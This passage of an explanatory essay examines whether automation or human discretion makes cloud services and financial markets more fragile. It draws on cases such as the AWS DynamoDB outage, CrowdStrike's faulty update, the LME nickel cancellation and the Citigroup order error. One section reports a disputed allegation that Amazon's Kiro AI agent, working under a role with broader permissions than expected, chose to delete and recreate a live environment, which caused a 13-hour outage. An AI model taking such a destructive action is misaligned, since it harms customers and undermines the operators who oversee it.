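Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly cutting the load. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and some reports lacked the details needed to confirm the mechanism.

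### AWS, October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that interfered with each other. The program maintained the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. DNS records translate a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of these records, too many for people to keep up to date by hand.

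One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the latest list. Before it starts, each Enactor checks once that its list is newer than the one in use.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, the Planner wrote many newer lists. Another Enactor applied the newest one and began deleting outdated lists. Then the slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date, like the operator's voltage reading. The clean-up deleted the old list, which was now in use, and this left DynamoDB's record empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

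The deletion also left the system in a state that blocked further updates by any Enactor, so people had to repair it. They identified the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the record by 2:25 a.m. AWS ran three Enactors so that the service could survive the loss of one, but this fault could occur only with at least two running.

#### After the repair

Customers still could not start new virtual machines on EC2, the AWS service that rents them out. EC2's management system must hold a current lease on a physical server before it can put a new virtual machine there. It needs DynamoDB to renew these leases, and many had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they finished. It put them back in the queue and made no progress.

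AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload sustained itself after the DNS fault that caused it was gone. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the system had renewed every lease.

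Health checks caused the next problem. A backlog delayed the network settings for new virtual machines, and the health-check system brought some of them into service before their connections were ready. Checks alternated between failing and passing, even where the machines were healthy. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which took working load-balancer capacity out of service. (A load balancer distributes requests among servers.) Some applications no longer had enough capacity to serve their users.

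AWS's monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

The engineers used discretion well here. Under the rule, a failed check counted as evidence of a broken machine, and the engineers worked out that it no longer was. But it took them two and three-quarter hours from the first detection, and they wanted the rule back as soon as conditions were normal.

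Another automatic repair caused problems at Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift replaces machines whose credentials have expired. Because new machines were scarce, the replacements stalled partway and left some customers' databases unavailable. Staff stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m., but didn't restore the last databases until the early hours of 21 October.

During the outage, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies.

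### A human command at Facebook

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with maintenance work. Facebook (2021) traced it to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network linking its data centres. According to the company's account, quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*, engineers issued a command to assess available capacity, and it disconnected every data centre. An automatic audit should have blocked the command, but the audit program had a bug.

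A fixed rule then made the outage worse. Each of Facebook's DNS servers stops advertising the network routes that lead to it if it can't reach the data centres. This makes sense when a single site has lost its connection, because other sites can answer instead. On that day every site had lost its connection, so all the servers withdrew their routes. The rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, although the DNS servers still worked.

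Users would have lost Facebook even without that rule, since the data centres behind the DNS servers were cut off. But the loss of DNS also disabled many of the tools engineers normally used to find and fix faults. Technicians had to repair equipment on site, and security procedures delayed their access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Engineers also had to restart carefully, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Data centres cause a larger version of this problem when they leave the grid.

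### CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers that ran its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a program meant to check such files had a bug and let this one through. The company trusted the check, partly because earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. Computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

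Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. People had to repair many of these by hand, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts may be unable to download a correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97% of sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation.

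So many computers failed because they all received the same fault at nearly the same time, not because they brought each other down in a cascade. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files had neither safeguard because they were supposed to keep pace with new kinds of attack. But the 19 July file was meant to gather information about possible new techniques, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done little harm.

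### The outages of 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 resembled the ten-server example. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry users' traffic to Exchange Online, its e-mail service, and other Microsoft 365 services. That day some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateways would have coped if the defect had not made heavily loaded servers stop responding.

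Traffic management then redirected requests from the unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which became overloaded. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point. A mechanism that should have contained the failure also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*. Recovery was slow because staff had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and return it to use.

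In February an automatic job at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses belonging to customers before engineers reversed the change. The job was supposed to remove only unused blocks, but it treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). In October, after a cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, faulty control logic contributed to an outage of about six hours. The automated systems in these outages all followed fixed rules.

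#### Did an AI agent cause an outage?

The best-known allegation concerns an AWS outage in December 2025 that became public in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

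Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had misconfigured the access controls, and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for permission before acting, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

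The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Excessive permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. Neither account establishes whether an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted it, which is what matters for judging the effect of removing human discretion. Amazon has since required peer review of access to live systems, but The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

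In March 2026, Amazon responded to another Financial Times report, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had acted on bad advice the tool drew from an out-of-date internal wiki. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of the November outage. The public evidence therefore links an AI agent's own action to one small outage, and the operator disputes that the agent was to blame.

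### The outages that didn't happen

Returning these decisions to people would not remove the errors that start many outages. Huang and colleagues attribute about 45% of the triggers in their survey to either engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes, or undetected software bugs. Because that figure combines the two and covers only metastable failures, it can't be compared with an error rate for automation. They also warn that engineers who change code or settings without understanding such a failure can make it worse and create the conditions for another. In a common pattern, people introduce a fault and automatic reactions then enlarge it, as happened at Facebook.

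Automatic recovery also prevents outages, but public records are a poor guide to how many. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem has a broad and significant impact on customers. If a server breaks and failover moves its work elsewhere within seconds, there is no such impact to report. If failover acts 1,000 times in a year, helping 999 times and causing an outage once, the public record will contain only the outage.

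Microsoft's outage revealed the kind of case that usually goes unreported, in which automation probably kept a service working. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that about 15 hours before the outage began, Teams switched from one gateway system to the other, as Microsoft designed it to do during disruptions. Outsiders know about the switch only because the extra traffic later contributed to a larger failure.

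To judge whether failover is worthwhile, we would need a company's logs of every time failover acted and an estimate of what would have happened without it. A company could get a better answer by switching failover off on randomly chosen machines, but that would put the customers on those machines at risk. Without such data, engineers can learn from the investigated outages how automation fails, but not whether people would have done better overall.

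### What the operators changed

In a staged rollout, a company installs a change on a small group of machines first and extends it to more only if those keep working properly. CrowdStrike promised to do this for its data files and to give customers more control over when they receive them. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported that the company had added further deployment stages and checks by 6 August 2024. A staged rollout would very probably have exposed the July fault in the first group, because computers crashed as soon as they loaded the file.

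Staged rollouts work less well against faults that appear only under unusual conditions. Microsoft rolled out its defective change gradually over several weeks, then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Its load tests also missed the defect, because they used different traffic and mostly machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on machines with more cores. No reasonable waiting period would have caught the defect unless the first group to receive the change had also faced the heavy load of 12 November.

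AWS said it would add a different kind of limit to its load balancers, called "velocity control", which restricts how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. In the ten-server example, a rule against removing more than two servers would keep the eight slow ones in use, and they could still answer up to 800 of the 850 requests. But if a third server actually breaks, customers will keep reaching it until someone steps in. The limit is also a fixed rule, but it keeps the service working while engineers investigate.

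AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it had fixed the fault, and planned tests of the EC2 recovery process that had collapsed. To handle overloads, it also planned to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue in the system that distributes network settings to EC2 machines. Limiting retries has a similar effect. If programs could send only one retry for every ten new requests, the service in the earlier example would receive at most 880 requests a second instead of 2,400, and would recover without help.

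Microsoft plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller sections to limit how far a failure in one can spread. Perrow proposed this kind of decoupling and expected its disadvantage, which is that a section that runs short can draw less spare capacity from the others.

Choosing any of these limits requires some idea of how close a service is to failing. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues, simulations and small working imitations of a service to predict when it becomes vulnerable. Engineers can use the results to set limits in advance, when they have time to weigh the cost of spare capacity against the risk of an outage.

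## Do markets fare better when people keep the decision?

Outsiders have little data for comparing people with automation in cloud services, but stock exchanges record every order, and some records show what kind of trader placed it. Researchers have used these records to find out who buys during sudden price falls and what changed when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sent its human traders home in March 2020.

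### Who buys when prices fall fast

Traders supply liquidity by posting standing orders and demand it by trading immediately against someone else's order. When prices fall suddenly, traders who leave their standing buy orders in place slow the decline, and those who sell at whatever price is on offer speed it up.

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, examined whether high-frequency traders cause extreme price moves or help absorb them. On average, these traders absorbed the imbalances that others created, and there was little evidence that they caused the moves. But they did this only when a single stock moved sharply, and demanded more liquidity than they supplied when several did so at once.

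An early version of the study used Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*. A ten-second interval counted as extreme if the price moved more than in 99.9% of such intervals, or if a statistical test detected a jump. A US trading day has 2,340 of these intervals, so the first criterion alone picks out two or three a day in each stock. Most of the extreme movements were far from crashes, although those years include the financial crisis.

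The difference between one stock and many probably comes from the buyer's risk. A firm that buys one falling stock can protect itself by selling similar stocks or an index future. When many stocks fall at once, all its purchases lose money, and it may reach its risk limit just when sellers most need a buyer.

A contract might keep such firms in the market. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) studied designated market makers, firms that had agreed with the Paris exchange to keep offering to buy and sell in return for lower fees. All of them were high-frequency traders. The data covered every order in 37 large French stocks in 2013 and included the type of trader. Bellia and colleagues found 148 stretches in which a price fell steadily and unusually fast for its recent volatility. On average, these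 lasted nine and a half minutes and lowered the price by 1.35%.

Of these falls, 121 involved only one stock or a few. The other 27 happened on two days, with 14 stocks falling together on one and 13 on the other.

| Type of trader | Falls in one stock or a few | Falls in many stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banks' fast trading for their own account | Sold early | Sold early and in the middle |
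| Market makers at investment banks | Bought throughout | Sold in the last third of the fall |
| Market makers at specialist high-frequency firms | Bought, but less consistently | Sold in the middle third |
| Traders not classed as high-frequency | Bought mainly during the recovery | Bought throughout the fall |

The contract required little of the market makers in a crisis. They had to quote both buying and selling prices 95% of the time, which allowed about 25 minutes of absence in a session of eight and a half hours, enough to miss two average falls. A firm could also keep quoting but offer worse prices. The exchange paid nothing extra for buying when the market was under stress.

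The evidence on falls in many stocks is weaker than the count of 27 events suggests, because the events happened on only two days and those on the same day share a cause. The news on one day was a French austerity budget, and the other day had no obvious news. Bellia and colleagues think the market makers were right to read the early selling as informed, since prices mostly stayed lower afterwards. But the falls also went too far, as prices then recovered by an average of 0.78% after the falls in many stocks, compared with 0.33% after the others.

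The French regulator classified traders by how quickly they cancelled orders, so a pension fund's slow trading program falls in the same group as a person at a keyboard. The data therefore do not establish that people bought while machines sold. The studies compare fast trading with slow trading and do not separate programs that follow fixed rules from learning algorithms. The data also predate AI agents built on language models.

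People can't react fast enough to buy or sell during the briefest crashes. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined crashes lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010, and called the behaviour of high-frequency traders ambiguous. The evidence gives some support to the premise that automated traders move together when many stocks fall, but it does not establish that people in their place would have bought.

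### The empty trading floor

The closure of the NYSE floor comes closer to a test of removing people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), the exchange's owner announced the closure on 18 March 2020, after employees tested positive for COVID-19. Floor trading stopped on 23 March while electronic trading continued, and the floor reopened with restrictions on 26 May.

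*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks, which never had floor traders, to separate the effect of the closure from that of the pandemic, which was disrupting every market at the time. If the cost of a trade rose from 10 cents to 16 on the NYSE and from 10 cents to 15 on Nasdaq, five cents of the NYSE increase would be due to the general turmoil and one cent to the closure. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups of stocks would have changed by the same amount without the closure.

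Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq, and pricing errors, which are temporary departures of the price from a stock's estimated value, grew. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023), from a co-author's university, reports that these errors grew by 2% to 6%, so an error of 10 cents would have grown to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents.

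The researchers used two partial reopenings, which allowed different activities, to look for the reason. Ringgenberg and colleagues conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch told his university that clients can give floor brokers some latitude in how to trade for them. That latitude is discretion in the sense used here, but the study did not separate its effect from that of conversation.

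An older change at the same exchange suggests the same thing. At the end of 2006, the NYSE greatly expanded electronic trading and reduced the role of the floor. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* reports that trades became faster, but trading costs and short-lived price swings increased as floor activity fell.

But the closing auction, in which the exchange matches orders at a single price at 4 p.m., seems to have improved when the floor brokers left. Hu and Murphy (2020) explain in *Vestigial Tails?* that most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50, while floor brokers could add or change theirs until ten seconds before the close. The exchange published a running estimate of the closing price but left the brokers' orders out of it until 3:55.

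During the closure, the share of the final auction volume that the exchange could already match at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, and the gap between the estimated price and the final one shrank by about 31%. Hu and Murphy also measured these changes against Nasdaq, and the changes disappeared when the floor reopened. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* also finds that price changes in the closing auction are more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, which suggests that large last-minute orders push the price too far.

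The two groups of researchers disagree about the auction. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes a working-paper version of the study by Ringgenberg and colleagues, which found that the closure did the most harm around the opening and closing auctions. The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. An auction can become more predictable while trading around it becomes more expensive. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privileges at the close may partly subsidise firms that support trading during the day.

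The closure removed both human judgement and special access to the auction, so neither result isolates the effect of judgement. Cox and Woods (2021), in *COVID-19 and market structure dynamics*, found that algorithmic trading also declined during the suspension, and that the remaining algorithms appeared to improve the market.

At most, the closure is evidence that floor traders help modestly during the day and probably do harm at the close. It is weak evidence about fragility, because slightly larger pricing errors over two months don't show whether a given shock would cause a smaller crash in a market with a floor.

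### A bank run without a trading algorithm

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 because its customers chose to withdraw their money. On the evening of 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

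Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days in September 2008. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was faster partly because customers could warn each other in group chats and on social media, and move millions of dollars from their phones. But a person still decided on each withdrawal and the bank's software only carried it out, so automating execution can speed up a run even when people keep the decision.

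The depositors judged well for themselves. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and the bonds it still held had lost value as interest rates rose. A start-up that left its money in the bank had almost nothing to gain and risked being unable to pay its staff. Many start-ups had the same investors, who told them to withdraw. This is close to the choice in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, where each institution leaves because it expects the others to.

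The bank's managers had little more than a day to act. They tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve against the bank's bonds, but the review found that the bank had not tested the arrangements that year and could not move the bonds quickly enough. The managers had the authority to borrow and knew they needed to, but they had not made the preparations that would have let them do it in time.

Officials had a weekend to respond, and on Sunday 12 March they used an exception in the law to protect all the bank's depositors, including those with more than the usual insured limit of $250,000. The Federal Reserve also announced a new lending programme for other banks. A fixed insurance limit makes no allowance for the danger, present that weekend, that customers of other banks would rush to withdraw their money on Monday.

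The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, a loss it recovers from banks. Large depositors may also watch their banks less carefully if they expect another rescue. Officials couldn't avoid this by staying silent about their intentions, since depositors can learn from what they did.

### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

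On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, reconstructs the events almost minute by minute. The limits and the selling program all followed fixed rules.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares that tracked an index. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

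A check of the total should have revealed the mistake, but a data feed had failed, so one part of the screen used a default price of −1 instead of the real price and showed −58,000,000. This looked like the expected $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m., the system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with 18 visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader could not override, but most reported soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss with one click. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks. A final window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

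The hard blocks had already stopped $248 billion of the basket because some of its individual orders were too large. The next system rejected another $7 billion and passed the rest to a program designed to spread the sales over the day. Automatic controls then suspended $163 billion of orders as they began to trade. By the time the trader cancelled the basket, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the original order.

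Even that coincided with a sharp market fall. An index of European shares outside the UK dropped to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, which oversees the soundness of banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

Judgement also helped to end the incident. At 9:07, the trader looked at a separate screen that measured the desk's risk. The client trade should have left the bank with a $1.075 billion position that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, the screen showed a growing $800 million bet on a fall. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

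No one else had made the connection. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read news services to find out why. A second team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

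The warnings appeared before any orders had reached the market, so the trader had plenty of time, and a few minutes spent reading them would have done little harm. Once the sale began, the selling program worked slowly enough to leave time to notice the mistake. If it had sent every order at once, the trader's discovery 11 minutes later might have been useless.

A simple rule would have worked better than either the warnings or the rescue. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled the whole order. A limit on individual orders at 95% of a stock's average daily volume, which the bank applied to some other trades, would have done the same.

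Another control failed because of a human decision that had once made sense. The control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. They did not review it for two years, so the 15% threshold stayed in force after the judgement behind it had gone out of date.

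### The nickel trades that officials cancelled

People had several hours to intervene in the London nickel market on 8 March 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fears about supply, and a large Chinese producer, Tsingshan, had bet heavily on a falling price. As the price rose, traders who had bet against nickel had to put up more collateral or buy nickel to close their positions, and their buying pushed the price up further.

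Electronic trading on the London Metal Exchange (LME) opened at 1 a.m. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports that the price of nickel doubled to more than $100,000 a tonne within a few hours. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m., according to Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades*. Later that day, it cancelled all of that morning's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion.

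Suspending trading stopped the price from rising further. Cancelling the trades let the exchange disregard the earlier rise and use Monday's closing price to calculate how much collateral traders owed. The exchange estimated that members would have had to post almost $20 billion at the morning's prices, and several might have defaulted. Their defaults could have spread losses to firms that had never traded nickel.

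The cancellation shifted the cost to people who had sold at the high prices. The hedge fund Elliott said it lost about $456 million in profit, and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) reports Jane Street's objection that traders need confidence that an exchange will respect trades made in good faith. Losing that confidence can make a market more fragile, because a seller who thinks officials may cancel a profitable trade has less reason to sell into the next price spike, when the market needs sellers.

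The High Court rejected both firms' claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. One appeal judge called the price move a "once in a generation event". City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* quotes the court's finding that the law required the exchange to have the power to cancel trades after an extreme price move. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* reports that the court also accepted that Elliott's cancelled trades counted as property, but held that Elliott's rights had always been subject to that power.

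These rulings settle whether the exchange acted lawfully. Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024) explains that courts can review the exchange's decisions because it exercises regulatory functions. In such a review, judges ask whether an institution stayed within its powers and acted rationally and fairly, but they do not decide whether another decision would have worked better.

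Earlier that morning, discretion had probably made the trouble worse. The UK's conduct regulator, which fined the exchange £9.2 million in March 2025, found that only fairly junior staff had been on duty overnight. They suspended the price bands, automatic limits that reject orders too far from recent prices, and the price then rose faster. Senior managers, who had the authority to close the market, did not learn in time how serious the situation was.

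People first switched off a fixed rule that counteracted the disturbance, then used exceptional powers to undo the result. An earlier halt would have left fewer trades to cancel. The case supports giving people authority over an extreme event, but it also supports deciding in advance who may switch off a safeguard and when they must wake someone up.

### The Bank of England becomes a buyer

In September 2022, the Bank of England faced the kind of leveraged selling described earlier. Many British pension funds used investment funds that borrowed money to hold more gilts (UK government bonds). If gilt prices fell, these investment funds had to supply more collateral or sell gilts to reduce their borrowing. Contracts and risk limits required this, not an AI's decisions.

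On Friday 23 September, the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Gilt prices fell, and the funds began to sell. Pension trustees often had other assets that could have supplied the missing collateral, but they could not sell those assets and transfer the money quickly enough, and the delay made forced sales more likely. Some funds served many small pension schemes, each of which had to make its own arrangements.

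Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank, described the next few days in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 5 October. Fund managers had warned the Bank on the evening of 27 September that several funds were likely to have no equity left by the next morning. The resulting sales could have reached at least £50 billion in a short time, compared with normal trading of about £12 billion a day.

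On 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts at auctions until 14 October, initially up to £5 billion a day. The interest rate on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, dropped by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank had bought only about £1 billion, so its promise evidently mattered more than the first purchases. The promise meant that traders no longer had to fear that nobody would buy the gilts in the next forced sale.

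Prices fell again in October despite the support, and the Bank doubled its daily limit and also began to buy inflation-linked gilts. It stuck to the closing date, which pushed pension funds to finish raising cash. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts in total and had sold them all by January 2023, at a profit.

Prices also responded to changes in government policy in October, but it is hard to explain the result by later political events because prices had already made a large recovery on the day the Bank announced its intervention. The evidence that the Bank interrupted a fire sale is strong, although it can't show how far prices would otherwise have fallen.

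The decision also carried risks. The Bank was raising interest rates to reduce inflation and had planned to start selling gilts within days, so it had to postpone those sales and explain why it was buying. The Treasury had agreed to cover any losses. If investors came to expect similar help, they might again borrow too much. The Bank limited that danger by making the purchases temporary and setting minimum interest rates at its auctions, so it did not have to buy at any price.

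### When discretion helped

The Bank's staff had information that the funds' selling rules did not use. Fund managers could tell the Bank that they were selling because they needed collateral, and that pension schemes would send more cash given a few weeks. A buyer who knew this could treat part of the price fall as temporary. The Citigroup trader also succeeded by using outside knowledge. Only someone who remembered the client's order would have known that the risk screen should show a gain from rising prices.

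Knowing about a problem was of little use without the authority and means to act on it. The Bank could create money and start buying the same day. The LME could close the market and cancel trades, but its night staff did not alert the people with the authority to do so. Silicon Valley Bank knew it needed cash and was allowed to borrow it, but could not get its bonds to the lender in time.

The useful decisions took minutes at Citigroup, hours at the LME and days in the gilt market. But in the 2010 flash crash, the price was already collapsing too fast for people to discuss what to do when an automatic pause took effect. Even when people had time, they did not always use good judgement. The Citigroup trader could have taken the time to read the warnings, and the LME's staff had hours before the suspension.

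The depositors of Silicon Valley Bank had all three advantages. They knew their money was uninsured, they were free to move it, and those who acted early had enough time. Their withdrawals protected their own companies but destroyed the bank. The Bank of England, whose job was to protect the financial system, had a reason to buy when others had good reasons to sell. Most traders do not have that job, so giving them back a decision that a program now makes would not necessarily make a market less fragile.

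## Can a person supervise a machine that acts in seconds?

Many organisations keep a human on the loop to watch the machine and step in if something goes wrong. This is meant to combine the machine's speed with a person's judgement, but it often works less well than expected. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants. The machines she had in mind mostly followed fixed rules.

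A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator only what the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to be the rare and difficult cases, and automation also removes the daily practice that would have prepared the operator for them.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. When the output swings, he may not know whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. He also takes over only when something is already wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

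The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over from a machine at a moment's notice has to act on much less information. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire the same skill.

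Bainbridge concludes from vigilance experiments Mackworth published in 1950 that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If an operator paid attention for only the first half hour of an eight-hour shift, a fault at a random moment would have a 1 in 16 chance of occurring during that time. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and nobody at FirstEnergy noticed when theirs did in 2003. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

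The operator's task may also be impossible in principle. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and more accurate than a person, no person can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis for doing so if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

### Performance when the machine fails

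Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation should help while it works and do harm when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on tasks such as air traffic control and running an industrial process. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse.

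The average score was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over. Only nine of the experiments tested a takeover. After more automation, people did worse in five of them, about the same in three, and better in one.

The trade-off was sharper, with scores of +0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared machines that only supplied or analysed information with machines that also helped choose the action. This suggests that people cope better with a failure if they have been making the choices themselves, but the −0.90 comes from only the two experiments that tested a takeover. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some support from a flying task. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire than when the computer did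 both.

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, and they share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as measurements of control room operators. Lost practice is still a problem, though, and it may affect experienced staff more because they have more skill to lose.

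### When a human check lowers accuracy

A person can also spoil a decision that the machine would have got right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the AI was not an agent acting by itself.

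Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

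This is evidence against adding a human check to every decision by a more accurate machine, but accuracy doesn't reflect how much each mistake costs. Suppose a machine takes 100 actions, of which five are wrong and cost $1 million each. A supervisor stops three of the wrong ones but also needlessly stops five good ones, at a cost of $10,000 each. The share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 93%, but the loss falls from $5 million to $2.05 million. A supervisor who lowers accuracy can therefore still make a system less fragile if stopping an action costs little and the supervisor catches some of the costly errors.

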